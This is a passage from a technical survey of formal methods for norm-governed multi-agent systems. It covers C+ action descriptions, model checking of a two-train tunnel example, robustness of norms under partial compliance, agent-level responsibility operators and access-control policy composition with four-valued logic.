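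Two more laws like the last one take a from the tunnel to E and from E round to W again. Train b has matching laws for the opposite direction, from E through the tunnel to W and round to E again. The fluent `collision` is true when both trains are in the tunnel, and two `nonexecutable` laws then prevent them from moving. The action constant `enter(a)` is true when a goes from W, and `enter(b)` is true when b goes from E. There are two norms:

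`not-permitted enter(a) if loc(b)≠W`
`not-permitted enter(b) if loc(a)≠E`

A train may therefore enter only if the other is at the end where it comes out. In words, Sergot requires the other train to have "just emerged", but a state doesn't record how long a train has been standing somewhere, so a train that has been parked at W all day also counts.

Two trains with three positions each make nine states. In eight of them both trains can go or stay, which gives four transitions per state. After a collision they can only stay, so there is one more transition, and the total is 33. The first norm reddens every transition in which a goes from W while b is in the tunnel or at E. Since b can go or stay in both cases, that makes four. The second norm also reddens four, but one transition breaks both norms, so seven are red. In this table, (W, E) means that a is at W and b is at E:

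| Starting state | Who goes | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| (W, t) | a | (t, t), collision |
| (W, t) | both | (t, W) |
| (W, E) | a | (t, E) |
| (W, E) | b | (W, t) |
| (W, E) | both | (t, t), collision |
| (t, E) | b | (t, t), collision |
| (t, E) | both | (E, t) |

The only other transition that leads to a collision is the one in which two crashed trains stay where they are. In the second and last rows, one train enters the tunnel at the same end and in the same step as the other leaves it. The model doesn't count this as a collision, but real trains on a single track would meet head on, so it is good that the norms forbid it.

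### Checking for collisions in two ways

The property to check is that a green transition never takes the trains from a state without a collision to a state with one. For the satisfiability solver, one takes the literal completion for runs of one step, comp(Γ₁), and adds the opposite:

¬collision[0] ∧ trans[0]=green ∧ collision[1]

No assignment satisfies the result, because all three transitions into a collision are red. This finding extends to runs of any length, as in the wet floor example. The first condition, ¬collision[0], is needed because the transition in which two crashed trains remain in place is green.

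A model checker requires the same property to be written as a temporal formula. Sergot uses *Computation Tree Logic* (CTL), in which every temporal operator has two letters. The first is A for "on every run from here" or E for "on some run from here", and the second specifies when the formula has to hold.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AX φ, EX φ | φ holds in the next state, on every run or on some run |
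| AF φ, EF φ | φ holds now or at some later point |
| AG φ, EG φ | φ holds now and at every later point |
| A(φ U ψ), E(φ U ψ) | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every point before it |

CTL formulas are normally true or false of a state. Sergot evaluates them on a state together with the label of the step that leaves it, so that they can also mention the colour of that step. The safety property then becomes:

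`¬collision ∧ trans=green → AX ¬collision`

This formula is valid, meaning that it holds for all 33 transitions.

The description has no law that forbids collisions as such. Adding `not-permitted collision` would make the check worthless, even though avoiding collisions is the purpose of the norms. The green-green-green constraint would then make every transition into a collision red, so the formula would be valid even without the norms about entering. To test whether rules about actions are enough to avoid a bad state, one has to leave the state law out of the check, or count only the transitions that the action laws forbid directly.

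### Two obedient trains that never move

Now suppose that a is at W and b is at E. Each train can move only by entering the tunnel. The first norm forbids a from entering because b isn't at W, and the second forbids b from entering because a isn't at E. Of the four transitions from this state, only the one in which both trains stay is green. It leads back to the same state, so if both trains comply with the norms, neither will ever move.

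The trains can get into this position without breaking a rule. If a is at E and b is at W, each having just come through the tunnel, they only need to go round to the other side.

Sergot also checks the formula `EX trans=green`, which tests whether the trains can follow every step with a permitted one. The formula is valid because staying counts as an action, so it does not reveal the problem. It holds even after a collision.

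One could ask for a green transition in which somebody moves:

`EX (trans=green ∧ (a=go ∨ b=go))`

This fails for every step that ends in (W, E), as it should. But in other systems agents can be busy all the time without getting anywhere, and such a test would miss that. It is better to name what the system is for and ask whether a run of permitted steps leads there:

`EX E(trans=green U loc(a)=t)`

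This formula fails only for steps that end in (W, E). It has to include the colour, because `EX EF loc(a)=t`, which omits it, is valid, since a disobedient train can always enter the tunnel.

The stronger requirement that a train *will* eventually enter the tunnel fails because no norm obliges the trains to move, so either one can stay where it is forever. To make this requirement useful, one has to add an obligation to move or check only runs in which the trains don't idle.

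Norms that forbid too much can easily pass a check that nothing bad happens. If the norms banned both trains from the tunnel altogether, the trains would never collide and would always have a permitted step. Every safety check therefore needs a second check that the system can do what it is meant to do without breaking the norms.

Here it is enough to give one train priority by changing the first norm:

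`not-permitted enter(a) if loc(b)=t`

The only transition that changes colour is from (W, E), where train a may now enter the tunnel while b stays. The three transitions into a collision are still red, and each train has a permitted way into the tunnel from every state. However, the rule still lets a keep b out indefinitely by staying at W.

### When some agents disobey

The red transitions are still in the graph, so one can examine disobedience by changing the query. With the original norms, the formula `EF collision` is valid, so from every state the trains can crash if they ignore the rules. To assume that only a complies, one replaces `trans[0]=green` in the solver's query with a's own norm:

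¬collision[0] ∧ ¬(enter(a)[0] ∧ loc(b)[0]≠W) ∧ collision[1]

The solver now finds a run in which a is in the tunnel and b drives in from the east. By symmetry, b's obedience doesn't protect b either.

One can also ask what happens after a breach. Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009), in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, do this for technical faults. Their compiler adds faults to a model of a correct system, for instance by making a variable stick at its current value or change at random. They then check formulas such as these, where `injected` means that a fault is occurring:

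- `AG(injected → EF φ)`: after any fault, the system can still reach a state where φ holds.
- `AG(injected → AF φ)`: after any fault, it is certain to reach one.

The same patterns work for norms if `trans=red` replaces `injected`. With `loc(a)=E` as φ, the first pattern tests whether train a can still reach the eastern side after a breach. The train can do so after four of the seven red transitions, but not after the three that cause a collision.

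*On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) introduced *normative temporal logic*, whose operators assume that agents obey the norms. A normative system η is a set of forbidden transitions. The logic replaces A and E with O_η, "on every run that avoids the transitions in η", and P_η, "on some run that avoids them". If η contains the seven red transitions, the two findings about the trains can be written as short formulas. O_η G ¬collision is true in the eight states without a collision, and P_η F loc(a)=t is false in (W, E). Because each operator is indexed by a normative system, a single formula can compare two systems.

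### How many have to comply

In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) study when a norm still achieves its purpose even though only some agents comply. They note that an agent may break a norm because it didn't receive the message about it, is better off ignoring it, or is a computer virus. Punishing offenders is the usual remedy, but it requires detecting them and, on a network that crosses borders, being able to reach them.

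In their models, every transition belongs to one agent. *Implementing* a norm η for a group C means deleting the forbidden transitions that belong to members of C and leaving everyone else's in place. The norm is *effective* for an objective φ if φ holds in the initial state after all agents' forbidden transitions are deleted. Requiring every state to keep at least one outgoing transition excludes norms that leave an agent with nothing to do, but the norms for the trains would meet this requirement because staying is always allowed.

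| Notion | Definition |
|---|---|
| C is sufficient | φ holds whenever all of C comply, whoever else does |
| C is necessary | φ holds only if all of C comply |
| The norm is k-sufficient | φ holds whenever at least k agents comply, whoever they are |
| The norm is k-necessary | φ holds only if at least k agents comply |
| Resilience | the largest number of agents that can disobey, whoever they are, without φ failing |

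For simplicity, these models exclude simultaneous moves. The trains do move at the same time, but the definitions still apply if one deletes every transition in which a complying train breaks its own norm. For the objective of never colliding, compliance by both trains is necessary, and the resilience is zero.

A group C is sufficient only if the objective holds when C complies and when any larger group containing C complies, because extra compliance can make an objective fail. Take the objective that train a *can* get into the tunnel from (W, E). If only b complies, a can still get in by breaking its norm, but if a complies as well, the objective fails. This can't happen with a *universal* objective, one that only restricts what happens on all runs, such as never colliding. Extra compliance deletes more transitions, which leaves fewer runs on which the objective must hold. A single check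 with exactly the members of C complying therefore determines whether C is sufficient, and it takes polynomial time.

For arbitrary objectives, deciding any of the first four notions in the table is co-NP-complete. One group of agents is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency, but n agents form 2ⁿ groups, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Designing a norm is harder than checking one. If the designer trusts only the agents in C, deciding whether there is a norm for which C is sufficient is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

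Ågotnes and colleagues also define a logic, Norm Compliance CTL, in which [P]φ means that φ holds whenever the group of agents who comply has the property P. It can describe conditions that can't be expressed as a single number. In one of their examples, a plant won't overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works too. They suggest evaluating such formulas on systems described in nC+, but leave that to future work.

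### An error in a worked example

The main example in the 2009 article has four people at a conference who share a printer, two scanners and three computers. Person a needs the printer and a computer, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a computer, and d only a scanner. They take turns to pick things up or put them down. Everyone follows basic rules that forbid hoarding and require people to take something useful if it is free. The norm under study is that anyone who has everything they need must release it all at their next turn. The objective is that each person, again and again, eventually has everything they need. According to the article, this objective is met if a, b and c comply with the norm, or if a, b and d do.

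In *NORMC* (2012), Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes used a model checker for Norm Compliance CTL to test whether a norm for sharing six devices among four people achieves its objective. Each device is either free or held by one person, and it is one person's turn, so there are 5⁶ × 4 = 62,500 states, with 470,596 transitions between them. The check showed that the objective fails even if all four people comply. In one run, person a picks up a computer and puts it down again, b swaps the printer for a scanner and later swaps back, and c does the same as a. Only d ever has everything they need. The norm never obliges the others to release anything, because it applies only to people who have all they need, and no rule stops them from releasing devices too early.

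The fix is to add a rule that no agent may release anything until it has everything it needs. It is then enough for a, b and c to comply, but no longer enough for a, b and d to do so. If c does not follow the new rule, it can keep picking things up and putting them down forever without meeting its own needs, which the objective also covers.

This resembles the example of the two waiting trains, except that the agents keep moving. They all obey the norms, but most make no progress. One of the original authors helped to find the mistake, which had appeared in a published article with many correct proofs about robustness.

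NORMC is 228 lines of Haskell code, and users write their models in Haskell too. To check a formula [P]φ, it goes through every group with property P, deletes that group's forbidden transitions and checks φ on what remains, so the number of groups matters as much as the number of states. Kaźmierczak and colleagues built NORMC for learning and research and left out the standard techniques for handling large models.

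### Comparing and finding norms

A yes-or-no check doesn't show which of two norms is better if both achieve their purpose. For example, a speed limit of 10 miles per hour prevents accidents between autonomous cars but makes every journey slow. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, use this example to introduce a measure for settings where actions have random outcomes and agents collect rewards. Each agent makes the best plan it can on the assumption that the others follow some default behaviour, such as doing nothing. Let Eᵢ be the reward that agent i expects from this plan. A system is α-robust if every agent still gets at least α · Eᵢ when all of them carry out their plans at once. The slow speed limit has a high α and a low Eᵢ, and a looser limit may have the reverse, so a designer should compare the values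 of α · Eᵢ. Fernandez and colleagues find the largest α by solving one worst-case planning problem per agent. They have tried the method only on toy environments, and it assumes that every agent obeys the norms.

*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) compares candidate laws by their value and cost. In one example, two agents write to a shared store. A law gains value from whichever of eleven listed formulas hold once it is in force, and every action it forbids adds to its cost.

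Software can also search for a change that makes a system work. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do, with operators that grant or remove agents' actions in all states that meet a condition. For instance, one can remove `go` from train a's actions in every state where a is at W and b isn't, and then check what the trains can still achieve. This treats the norm as enforced, since train a can no longer take the forbidden step. Checking a formula takes polynomial time, as in ordinary ATL, but deciding whether some change of limited size would make a given formula true is NP-complete.

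### What an agent knows, and what the tools need

The norms for the trains only help if a train can tell where the other one is. Suppose train a knows only its own position. At W it can't distinguish the state in which it may enter from the two in which it may not, so it can be sure of complying only by never entering. Sergot assumes that the trains can observe each other, and adds a semaphore in a later version of the example.

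*Interpreted systems* can represent this. In the version that Ezekiel and Lomuscio use, a global state combines the local states of all agents and of their environment. Agent i *knows* φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ holds in every reachable global state in which i's local state is the same as now. For a train that sees only itself, K_a(loc(b)=W) is false everywhere. *Deontic interpreted systems*, which Lomuscio and Sergot introduced in 2003, also divide the states into green and red, so one can ask, for instance, whether an agent knows that another is in a red state. States in C+ and (C+)++ are global and are not made up of local states.

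Neither of the two model checkers that come up most often in this literature reads C+ laws. NuSMV takes a description of a transition system in its own language, together with formulas of temporal logic. In 2004 Sergot listed the use of C+ as an input language for it among the topics under development. MCMAS takes a program in a language called ISPL, which gives for each agent:

- its local states;
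- its actions;
- a protocol, which says what it may do in each local state;
- an evolution function, which gives its next local state.

The formulas to check can mention time, knowledge and the abilities of groups.

Anyone translating a C+ description by hand has to make the colour of each step part of a state, because standard CTL evaluates formulas on states alone. If each state also records the colour of the step that led to it, the nine states of the train example become fourteen, because five of them can result from either a green or a red step. In ISPL, the current states and actions completely determine the next state, so if a C+ action has several possible outcomes, the translator has to model the outcome as a choice made by the environment.

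### The cost of checking

Checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the description. Ten trains with three positions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and if each train can go or stay, there are up to about 60 million transitions. Keeping track of past events also enlarges the graph. Sergot gives the example of an auction that tolerates three invalid bids from a player but not a fourth. The description needs a counter for every player, and each counter multiplies the number of states.

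The difficulty of the problem therefore depends heavily on how the input represents the graph. For normative temporal logic, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish four versions of the problem, according to whether the model is an explicit list of states or a compact symbolic description, and whether the meaning of the norms' names is given or left open. The versions range in difficulty from polynomial to at least exponential time.

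In practice, symbolic methods, which handle large sets of states at once, can check much larger models than explicit methods, which list states individually. *ATL*AS* (2025) compares the two by checking what groups of agents can achieve in a model where a counter has to reach its maximum. The explicit method slowed down sharply beyond 100,000 states and took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000, while the symbolic method took under an hour and a half for more than three million.

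Reasoning about knowledge is more sensitive to added variables. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) deals with protocols in which some agents may be faulty. Adding a single variable that holds a count made the checks exceed a ten-minute limit with fewer agents than before.

Some recent work concerns the norms themselves rather than the size of the system. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) checks whether a safety property survives each of several possible changes to the norms. A single long formula can express this, with a part for every change. A more compact notation can make the formula exponentially shorter, but it makes the checking problem PSPACE-complete. Solda, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) add norms about time to answer set programming. They give a normal form that existing tools can process and, for one part of their language,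 a polynomial translation into linear temporal logic, which describes single runs.

Some systems of agents are small. *Agentproof* (2026) checks the workflow graphs of AI agents before the agents run. The real workflows in its collection had between 5 and 12 nodes, and its structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000. However, these graphs have one node for each stage of the work, not one for each combination of fluent values, so we can infer little from these times about how long a C+ description of the same agents would take to check.

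## Attributing a violation to one agent

Each norm in the tunnel example concerned one train, so it was always clear which train had broken it. The rule against a man and a woman being alone together is different, because it concerns where everybody is. Suppose all three occupants of the two rooms are in the left room, and b walks out, leaving a alone with c. The transition is red, and b seems to be at fault. But if several people can use the door at once, a could have left with b, and nobody would have broken the rule. In *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (in *Engineering Societies in the Agents World VIII*, Artikis, O'Hare and colleagues, 2008), Sergot lists other possible verdicts: perhaps c should have followed b, perhaps all three are collectively at fault, or perhaps nobody is. The transition's colour doesn't show who, if anyone, is at fault, because it applies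 to everyone's actions together.

### One agent's part of a step

*Agent strands in the action language nC+* (Craven and Sergot, 2008) therefore gives each agent its own part of a transition, called its *strand*. If e is the label of a transition, strand(x, e) is agent x's contribution to that transition. Craven leaves open what a contribution is, but the simplest choice is the values of x's own action constants. Suppose that a lifts one end of a table, b doesn't lift the other end, and a vase falls off. With this choice, a's strand contains the fact that a lifts, and b's strand contains the fact that b doesn't. The vase's fall is part of the transition's label but isn't in either agent's strand.

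An *agent-specific permission law* has the form `not-permitted(x) A if G` and marks transitions as red for agent x only:

red(x) = { (s, e, s′) ∈ R : s ∪ e ⊨ A ∧ G for some law `not-permitted(x) A if G` }

All other transitions are green(x). Only transitions get these colours, and the green-green-green constraint doesn't apply to them.

Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, also requires the absence of "moral luck". If two transitions start in the same state and x's strand is the same in both, they must have the same colour for x. Whether x complies then depends only on the starting state and on what x does. In the construction contract, a careful builder could take part in a red transition because the work happened to take too long. But under a norm specific to the builder, working safely in a given state is either always a breach or never one.

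The form of the law doesn't guarantee this property. Craven's definition lets A be any formula about actions, so it allows the law `not-permitted(b) lift(a)`, which puts b in breach for something a does. To avoid this, an author can use only x's own action constants in A and only fluents in G.

### Norms for the system and norms for an agent

Sergot calls the ordinary permission laws *system norms*. They express a designer's view of which states and transitions are acceptable. Agent-specific norms are meant to guide one agent, so they have to refer to things the agent can perceive and do. Forbidding agent a from making the vase fall would be pointless, because a may have no way of detecting the vase, can't predict what b will do, and may not even know that b exists.

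For a suite of rooms in a row, Sergot's chapter proposes agent-specific norms for recovering from a violation. Whenever a man and a woman are alone together somewhere, an alarm sounds. Every man must then move one room to the left and every woman one room to the right, and anyone who has no room on that side must stay put. While there is no alarm, people may go where they like. With only two rooms, the laws for the man b could be:

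`not-permitted(b) ¬move(b) if alarm ∧ loc(b)=right`
`not-permitted(b) move(b) if alarm ∧ loc(b)=left`

One can then check whether the agent-specific norms achieve what the system norms require. If everybody complies and any number of people can pass through a door at once, the system always gets out of a red state, since in the worst case all the men end up on one side and all the women on the other. It may enter another red state later, because these norms don't restrict anyone while the system is green.

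An optional *coherence constraint* links the two kinds of colour:

red(x) → trans=red, for every agent x

With this constraint, a transition is red for the system if it is red for any agent, but it can also be red for the system when it is green for every agent. When b walks out of the full room, no alarm has sounded yet, so the transition is green for all three people, although the green-green-green constraint makes it red for the system. Sergot considers such combinations common and often desirable.

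### Could the agent have complied?

An agent may break its norm because it didn't bother to comply or because the others left it no way to. To separate these cases, one has to compare the transition with its alternatives, meaning the transitions from the same starting state. Sergot has three operators for this, and iCCalc includes a model checker that evaluates them:

- `[alt]φ`: φ is true of every alternative.
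- `[x]φ`: φ is true of every alternative in which x's strand is the same.
- `[\x]φ`: φ is true of every alternative in which all the *other* agents' strands are the same.

The transition itself counts as one of its alternatives. The kinds of breach are then:

| Breach by x | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| avoidable ("sub-standard") | `red(x) ∧ ¬[\x]red(x)` | x could have complied even with everyone else acting as they did |
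| unavoidable | `[\x]red(x)` | given what the others did, x could not have complied |
| degenerate | `[alt]red(x)` | x could not have complied whatever anyone did |

A degenerate breach is an extreme kind of unavoidable breach and a sign of badly written norms. The debtor who must pay but has no cash would commit a degenerate breach if the obligation were specific to the debtor.

To see the other kinds, suppose that the door between the two rooms is so narrow that at most one person can pass in each step. The man a and the woman c are in the left room, and b is in the right one. The alarm is sounding, so a must stay, b must move left and c must move right. There are four possible steps:

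| Step | a | b | c | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody moves | complies | avoidable breach | avoidable breach | red |
| a moves right | avoidable breach | unavoidable breach | unavoidable breach | green |
| b moves left | complies | complies | unavoidable breach | green |
| c moves right | complies | unavoidable breach | complies | red |

If nobody moves, b and c can't use the narrow door as an excuse, because it was free. If b goes through it, c cannot.

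The last column shows how far the system's norms and the individuals' norms can differ. When a moves right, all three people break their own norms, but the two men are together again and the violation is over. When c moves right as she should, she leaves one man and joins the other, so the system is still in a red state. Every row contains a breach, so the coherence constraint would make all four steps red for the system, including the two that end the violation. The constraint is best left out here if the system colours are meant to show which steps help.

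The claim "every run in which all agents comply reaches a green state" is true here only because no run from this starting state has all agents complying. Here too, one has to check separately that compliance is possible.

Craven and Sergot also single out an agent that does "the best that it can" and fails because of the others. An example is b hurrying to the door when c gets there first. In terms of colours, b's breach is unavoidable, but it would be equally unavoidable if b had been asleep, because b's strand is "didn't move" in both cases. To distinguish these cases, the action description needs another action constant for *trying* to move, much as the auction had separate constants for attempted and valid bids.

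### Bringing something about unwittingly

The definition of an avoidable breach attributes the breach to x's own actions. Sergot extends this idea from breaches to any property φ of a transition. Agent x *brings it about* that φ if two conditions hold:

`E_x φ = [x]φ ∧ ¬[alt]φ`

First, x's action guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do and however chance events turn out. Second, φ was not inevitable, since at least one alternative lacks it. (This E is unrelated to the E of CTL.) The second condition doesn't mention x, but the first implies that φ holds in every alternative where x acts the same way, so x must act differently in any alternative without φ.

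A stronger operator expresses sole responsibility:

`E⁺_x φ = [x]φ ∧ ¬[\x]φ`

Here there must be an alternative in which φ does not hold and everyone else acts as before. If x is solely responsible for φ in this sense, no other single agent brings φ about at all. A breach by x is avoidable exactly when `E⁺_x red(x)` holds.

The two operators differ when one agent's contribution makes another's unnecessary. For example, two blind robots are pushing against the same spring-loaded door, and each is strong enough to keep it shut. Each robot's pushing guarantees that the door stays shut, and the door would spring open if neither pushed. Each robot therefore brings it about that the door stays shut, but neither is solely responsible.

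An agent can bring about a violation without being at fault. In the last row of the table, c obeys her own norm by moving through the narrow door. `E_c red(b)` is still true, because her move guarantees that b fails to comply, and b could have complied in a different step.

Sergot also uses the operators to distinguish three senses of the excuse "the others made me do it":

- The weakest is `E_x φ ∧ ¬E⁺_x φ`: x brought φ about, but what the others did was enough to guarantee it as well.
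- A stronger one is `[\x]E_x φ`: given what the others did, x would have brought φ about whatever x did.
- The strongest is `E_y E_x φ`, where one particular agent y brought it about that x brought φ about.

When c takes the door, b can use the strongest form and name c. No agent can use this form for an avoidable breach, because no agent can bring about another agent's avoidable breach.

### Two agents, a table and a vase

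The vase stands on a level table, with agent a at one end and agent b at the other. If exactly one agent lifts its end, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks.

| | b lifts | b doesn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| **a lifts** | vase stays | vase falls |
| **a doesn't lift** | vase falls | vase stays |

The vase therefore falls in two of the four cases: when only a lifts, and when only b does.

In the transition where a lifts and b doesn't, neither agent alone brings about the fall, so `E_a falls` and `E_b falls` are both false. Lifting by a doesn't guarantee the fall, because b could have lifted too, and b's inaction doesn't guarantee it, because a could have left the table alone. Their two strands together do guarantee it, and it was not inevitable, so a and b bring it about collectively. This doesn't require them to have cooperated or known of each other.

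For a group G, `[G]φ` means that φ is true of every alternative in which all members of G have the same strands. Simply replacing x by G in the definition of `E_x` gives groups that are too large. If a bystander c can't affect the table, a, b and c together also guarantee the fall, although c had nothing to do with it. Sergot considers two ways to exclude c:

- The *minimal* version requires that G guarantees φ and that no smaller group does. (The empty group counts as smaller, which rules out inevitable results.)
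- The *strict* version requires that G guarantees φ and that each member made a difference: had that member acted differently and everyone else the same, φ might not have held.

Both versions pick out exactly a and b for the vase. When b walks out of the full room and the door is wide enough for everyone, a and b again bring about the violation together under both versions, and c has no part in it. Since b leaves and a stays, the men end up in different rooms, and the transition is red whatever c does. If c had followed b, c would have been alone with b instead of a. If the door is narrow, a cannot leave with b, and b is solely responsible.

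The versions disagree when there are more contributors than necessary. Suppose three agents hold the spring-loaded door shut and any two would be enough. The minimal version picks out all three pairs. The strict version picks out no group, because the door would have stayed shut if any one of them had let go. Sergot finds the strict result natural, but it is awkward for attributing violations. If the door is a fire exit that nobody may block, each agent can say that the other two would have blocked it anyway. Under the strict version no group is responsible, while the minimal version at least identifies all three agents.

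### Intention, foresight and chance

Sergot calls this kind of agency "unwitting", meaning both inadvertent and unaware, and makes no assumptions about what agents intend, know or perceive. The agents at the table could be people, robots or devices that lift in response to a signal. The operators can therefore be used for simple components that don't reason, and Sergot plans to add factors such as joint intention later. But the operators also give the same result for a vandal who tilts the table on purpose as for a robot that has no sensor for the vase, and they don't capture whether a could have foreseen that b wouldn't lift. Deciding on blame or punishment requires this further information, some of which a logic of knowledge could supply.

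Chance causes a different problem. If a tilted table only sometimes makes the vase fall, the agents' actions no longer guarantee the fall, so nobody brings it about, even when it happens. For such cases, Sergot suggests a weaker notion, on which φ is true and would have been false had x acted differently. But if a could also have tilted the table by lowering its end, the vase might have fallen in that case too, so a would not be responsible for lifting under the weaker notion.

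All these definitions compare alternatives within a single step. If somebody saws through a table leg and the table collapses one step later, the collapse is by then inevitable, so no agent counts as bringing it about in that step. Sergot suggests looking at whole runs instead of single transitions, but leaves that for future work.

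## Testing whether access policies keep a system within its norms

Unlike the norms discussed so far, an access control can stop an agent, because it grants or refuses each request. Craven adds such controls to C+ as enforced policies, giving the language pC+, and combines pC+ with the norms of nC+ to give npC+. The policies determine which transitions the graph contains, and the norms colour those transitions.

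### How a request becomes an action

An action in pC+ has a subject, who performs it, and usually a target. When the account `left` reads a file, for example, the action is `left:read:file`. Without a policy, the accounts were free to read the file or not. In pC+ they are only free to ask, and an action happens exactly when its subject requests it and the policy allows it:

`left:read:file if [left requests read on file] ∧ [left:read:file is allowed]`

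A positive authorisation, `permitted(left:read:file) if G`, is a reason to allow the request, and a negative authorisation, with `denied` in place of `permitted`, is a reason to refuse it. A further rule determines how the two combine, for instance by allowing whatever is permitted and not denied. The keyword `permitted` helps to decide whether something can happen, while `not-permitted` only colours it red. The two therefore aren't opposites, despite their names, and Craven calls this overlap regrettable.

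The condition G can mention other actions in the same step. Suppose each account may read the file only if the other isn't reading it. If both ask at once, the graph has two transitions, one in which `left` reads the file and one in which `right` does, and the policy doesn't determine which happens. Craven notes that many policy languages can't handle rules like these, which depend on each other's negation.

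Unlike `oblig` in nC+, which is defined through permission, an `obligation` rule automatically triggers the request wherever its condition holds, though the authorisation rules may still deny it. This doesn't suit actions that a person has to choose to perform, so for those the system only records whether the subject fulfilled the obligation, and other rules can respond. In Craven's example, a user who has locked the password file must release it in an emergency. If the user doesn't, a second obligation triggers a request by the system to move the user's home directory into a restricted category. The violation, the request, its authorisation and the change all belong to a single transition, so the graph doesn't show the order in which they occur.

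### Combining policies with four outcomes

Different people often write different parts of a policy. Dantas, Bruns and Huth, in *A simple and expressive semantic framework for policy composition in access control*, wanted a systematic way to combine such parts, even when they come from different organisations. Craven adopts their approach, in which a policy can give four answers to a request:

- *p*: permitted;
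- *d*: denied;
- *n/a*: not applicable, because no rule covers the request;
- *in*: inconsistent, because there are grounds both for permitting and for denying it.

The four values come from a logic by Nuel Belnap, which is also the basis of Bruns and Huth's *Access Control via Belnap Logic*. One order ranks the values by how favourable they are to the request, with *d* lowest, *p* highest, and *n/a* and *in* side by side between them. A second order ranks them by how much information they contain, with *n/a* lowest, *in* highest, and *p* and *d* between them. The operators ∧ and ∨ take the greatest lower bound and least upper bound of two answers in the first order, and ⊗ and ⊕ do the same in the second. So ⊕ combines the information in two answers, and ⊗ keeps only the information they share.

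| First answer | Second answer | ∧ | ∨ | ⊗ | ⊕ | > |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | d | d | p | n/a | in | p |
| p | n/a | n/a | p | n/a | p | p |
| d | n/a | d | n/a | n/a | d | d |
| n/a | p | n/a | p | n/a | p | p |

The last column is the override operator. X > Y gives the answer of X, unless X isn't applicable, in which case it gives the answer of Y. It needs no new machinery:

X > Y = X ⊕ (−(X ⊕ ¬X) ⊗ Y)

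Here ¬ swaps *p* and *d*, and − swaps *n/a* and *in*. If X is *n/a*, X ⊕ ¬X is also *n/a*. The minus sign turns this into *in*, and *in* ⊗ Y is Y. If X has any other value, X ⊕ ¬X is *in*, the minus sign turns it into *n/a*, and Y has no effect.

The policy author designates one combination as the top policy, and a request is granted only if the top policy's answer is *p*. The other three answers lead to refusal, but they have different effects when policies are combined. Craven also discusses schemes with more values, which can represent a policy whose conditions can't be evaluated because a database is down. For a centralised system, Craven considers four values enough, since such faults aren't part of the policy.

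### Who may write to the catalogue

Craven's example for the override operator is a library with one user, Borges, who may be a reader, a librarian, both or neither. Three policies govern the catalogue:

- `l` permits librarians to read it and write to it.
- `rw` denies readers the right to write to it.
- `rr` permits readers to read it.

One might try to combine them with ∧, as in `l ∧ (rw ∧ rr)`. Craven's objection is that a librarian who isn't a reader would get the answer *n/a*. In fact this combination refuses every request. It gives *p* only if all three policies do, but `rw` has no rule about reading and `rr` has none about writing. The correct version is `l > (rw > rr)`, and ⊕ comes close:

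| Borges is | Request | `l ∧ (rw ∧ rr)` | `l ⊕ rw ⊕ rr` | `l > (rw > rr)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only a librarian | read or write | n/a | p | p |
| only a reader | read | n/a | p | p |
| only a reader | write | d | d | d |
| both | read | n/a | p | p |
| both | write | d | in | p |
| neither | read or write | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Combining the policies' answers with ⊕ fails only when a librarian who is also a reader wants to write. The answers then conflict, and ⊕ marks the conflict without resolving it. The override operator resolves it in the librarian's favour.

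### Four rooms and three sets of policies

To compare policies with norms, Craven returns to the example of four rooms in a square, where one man and one woman can each stay put or move clockwise or anticlockwise. They can't both use the same doorway in one step. The norm classifies the four states in which they are alone together as red.

The baseline is a policy that permits every request. Under this policy, there are seven ways to arrive in each red state, or 28 in all: nobody moves (one way), the man joins the woman (two), the woman joins the man (two), or they enter an empty room from opposite sides (two).

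The first set of policies lets the man go anywhere except clockwise into the top-left room, and lets the woman enter any room that the man isn't in. The second set also forbids the man to enter the woman's room, and requires the woman to stay where she is if she is alone and both neighbouring rooms are empty, which prevents the two from meeting in an empty room. The third set adds two obligations for when they are alone together: the man must move clockwise if the policy allows it, and otherwise the woman must move anticlockwise.

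| Policies | Transitions into red states | Of these, red | Transitions into red states, ignoring refused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| every request permitted | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| first set | 26 | 21 | 18 |
| second set | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| third set | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Craven gives the numbers in the first column and concludes from the 26 that the first set is very unsuccessful. That count understates the set's effect, because a transition's label includes refused requests. If the man walks in on the woman, for example, there is one transition in which she makes no request and another in which she asks to enter the room he is leaving and is refused. The last column counts each such pair once, and by that measure the first set removes ten of the 28 transitions, including all eight in which the woman joins the man. A policy that refused every request would show the problem more clearly. By Craven's count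 it would leave 36 transitions into red states, more than with no restrictions, even though nobody could move from a green state to a red one.

The second set shows why it is better to count transitions into red states than red transitions. It leaves no red transitions, because nobody can enter a red state from a green one. But if the man and the woman start out together, they can stay together forever without a red transition. The five remaining transitions into red states are all self-loops of this kind. Each red state has one, and the red state for the bottom-left room has a second, because the man may ask to move clockwise there but stays where he is.

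With the third set, a run can contain a red state only at the beginning. This depends on the obligations triggering requests automatically. If the man and the woman could ignore their obligations, the self-loops would return. If the system is certain to start in a green state and only permitted moves can change it, the second set is enough. For a larger building, requiring that no transition lead into a red state may be too strict, since some red states might take several steps to leave.

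### Questions about norms and policies together

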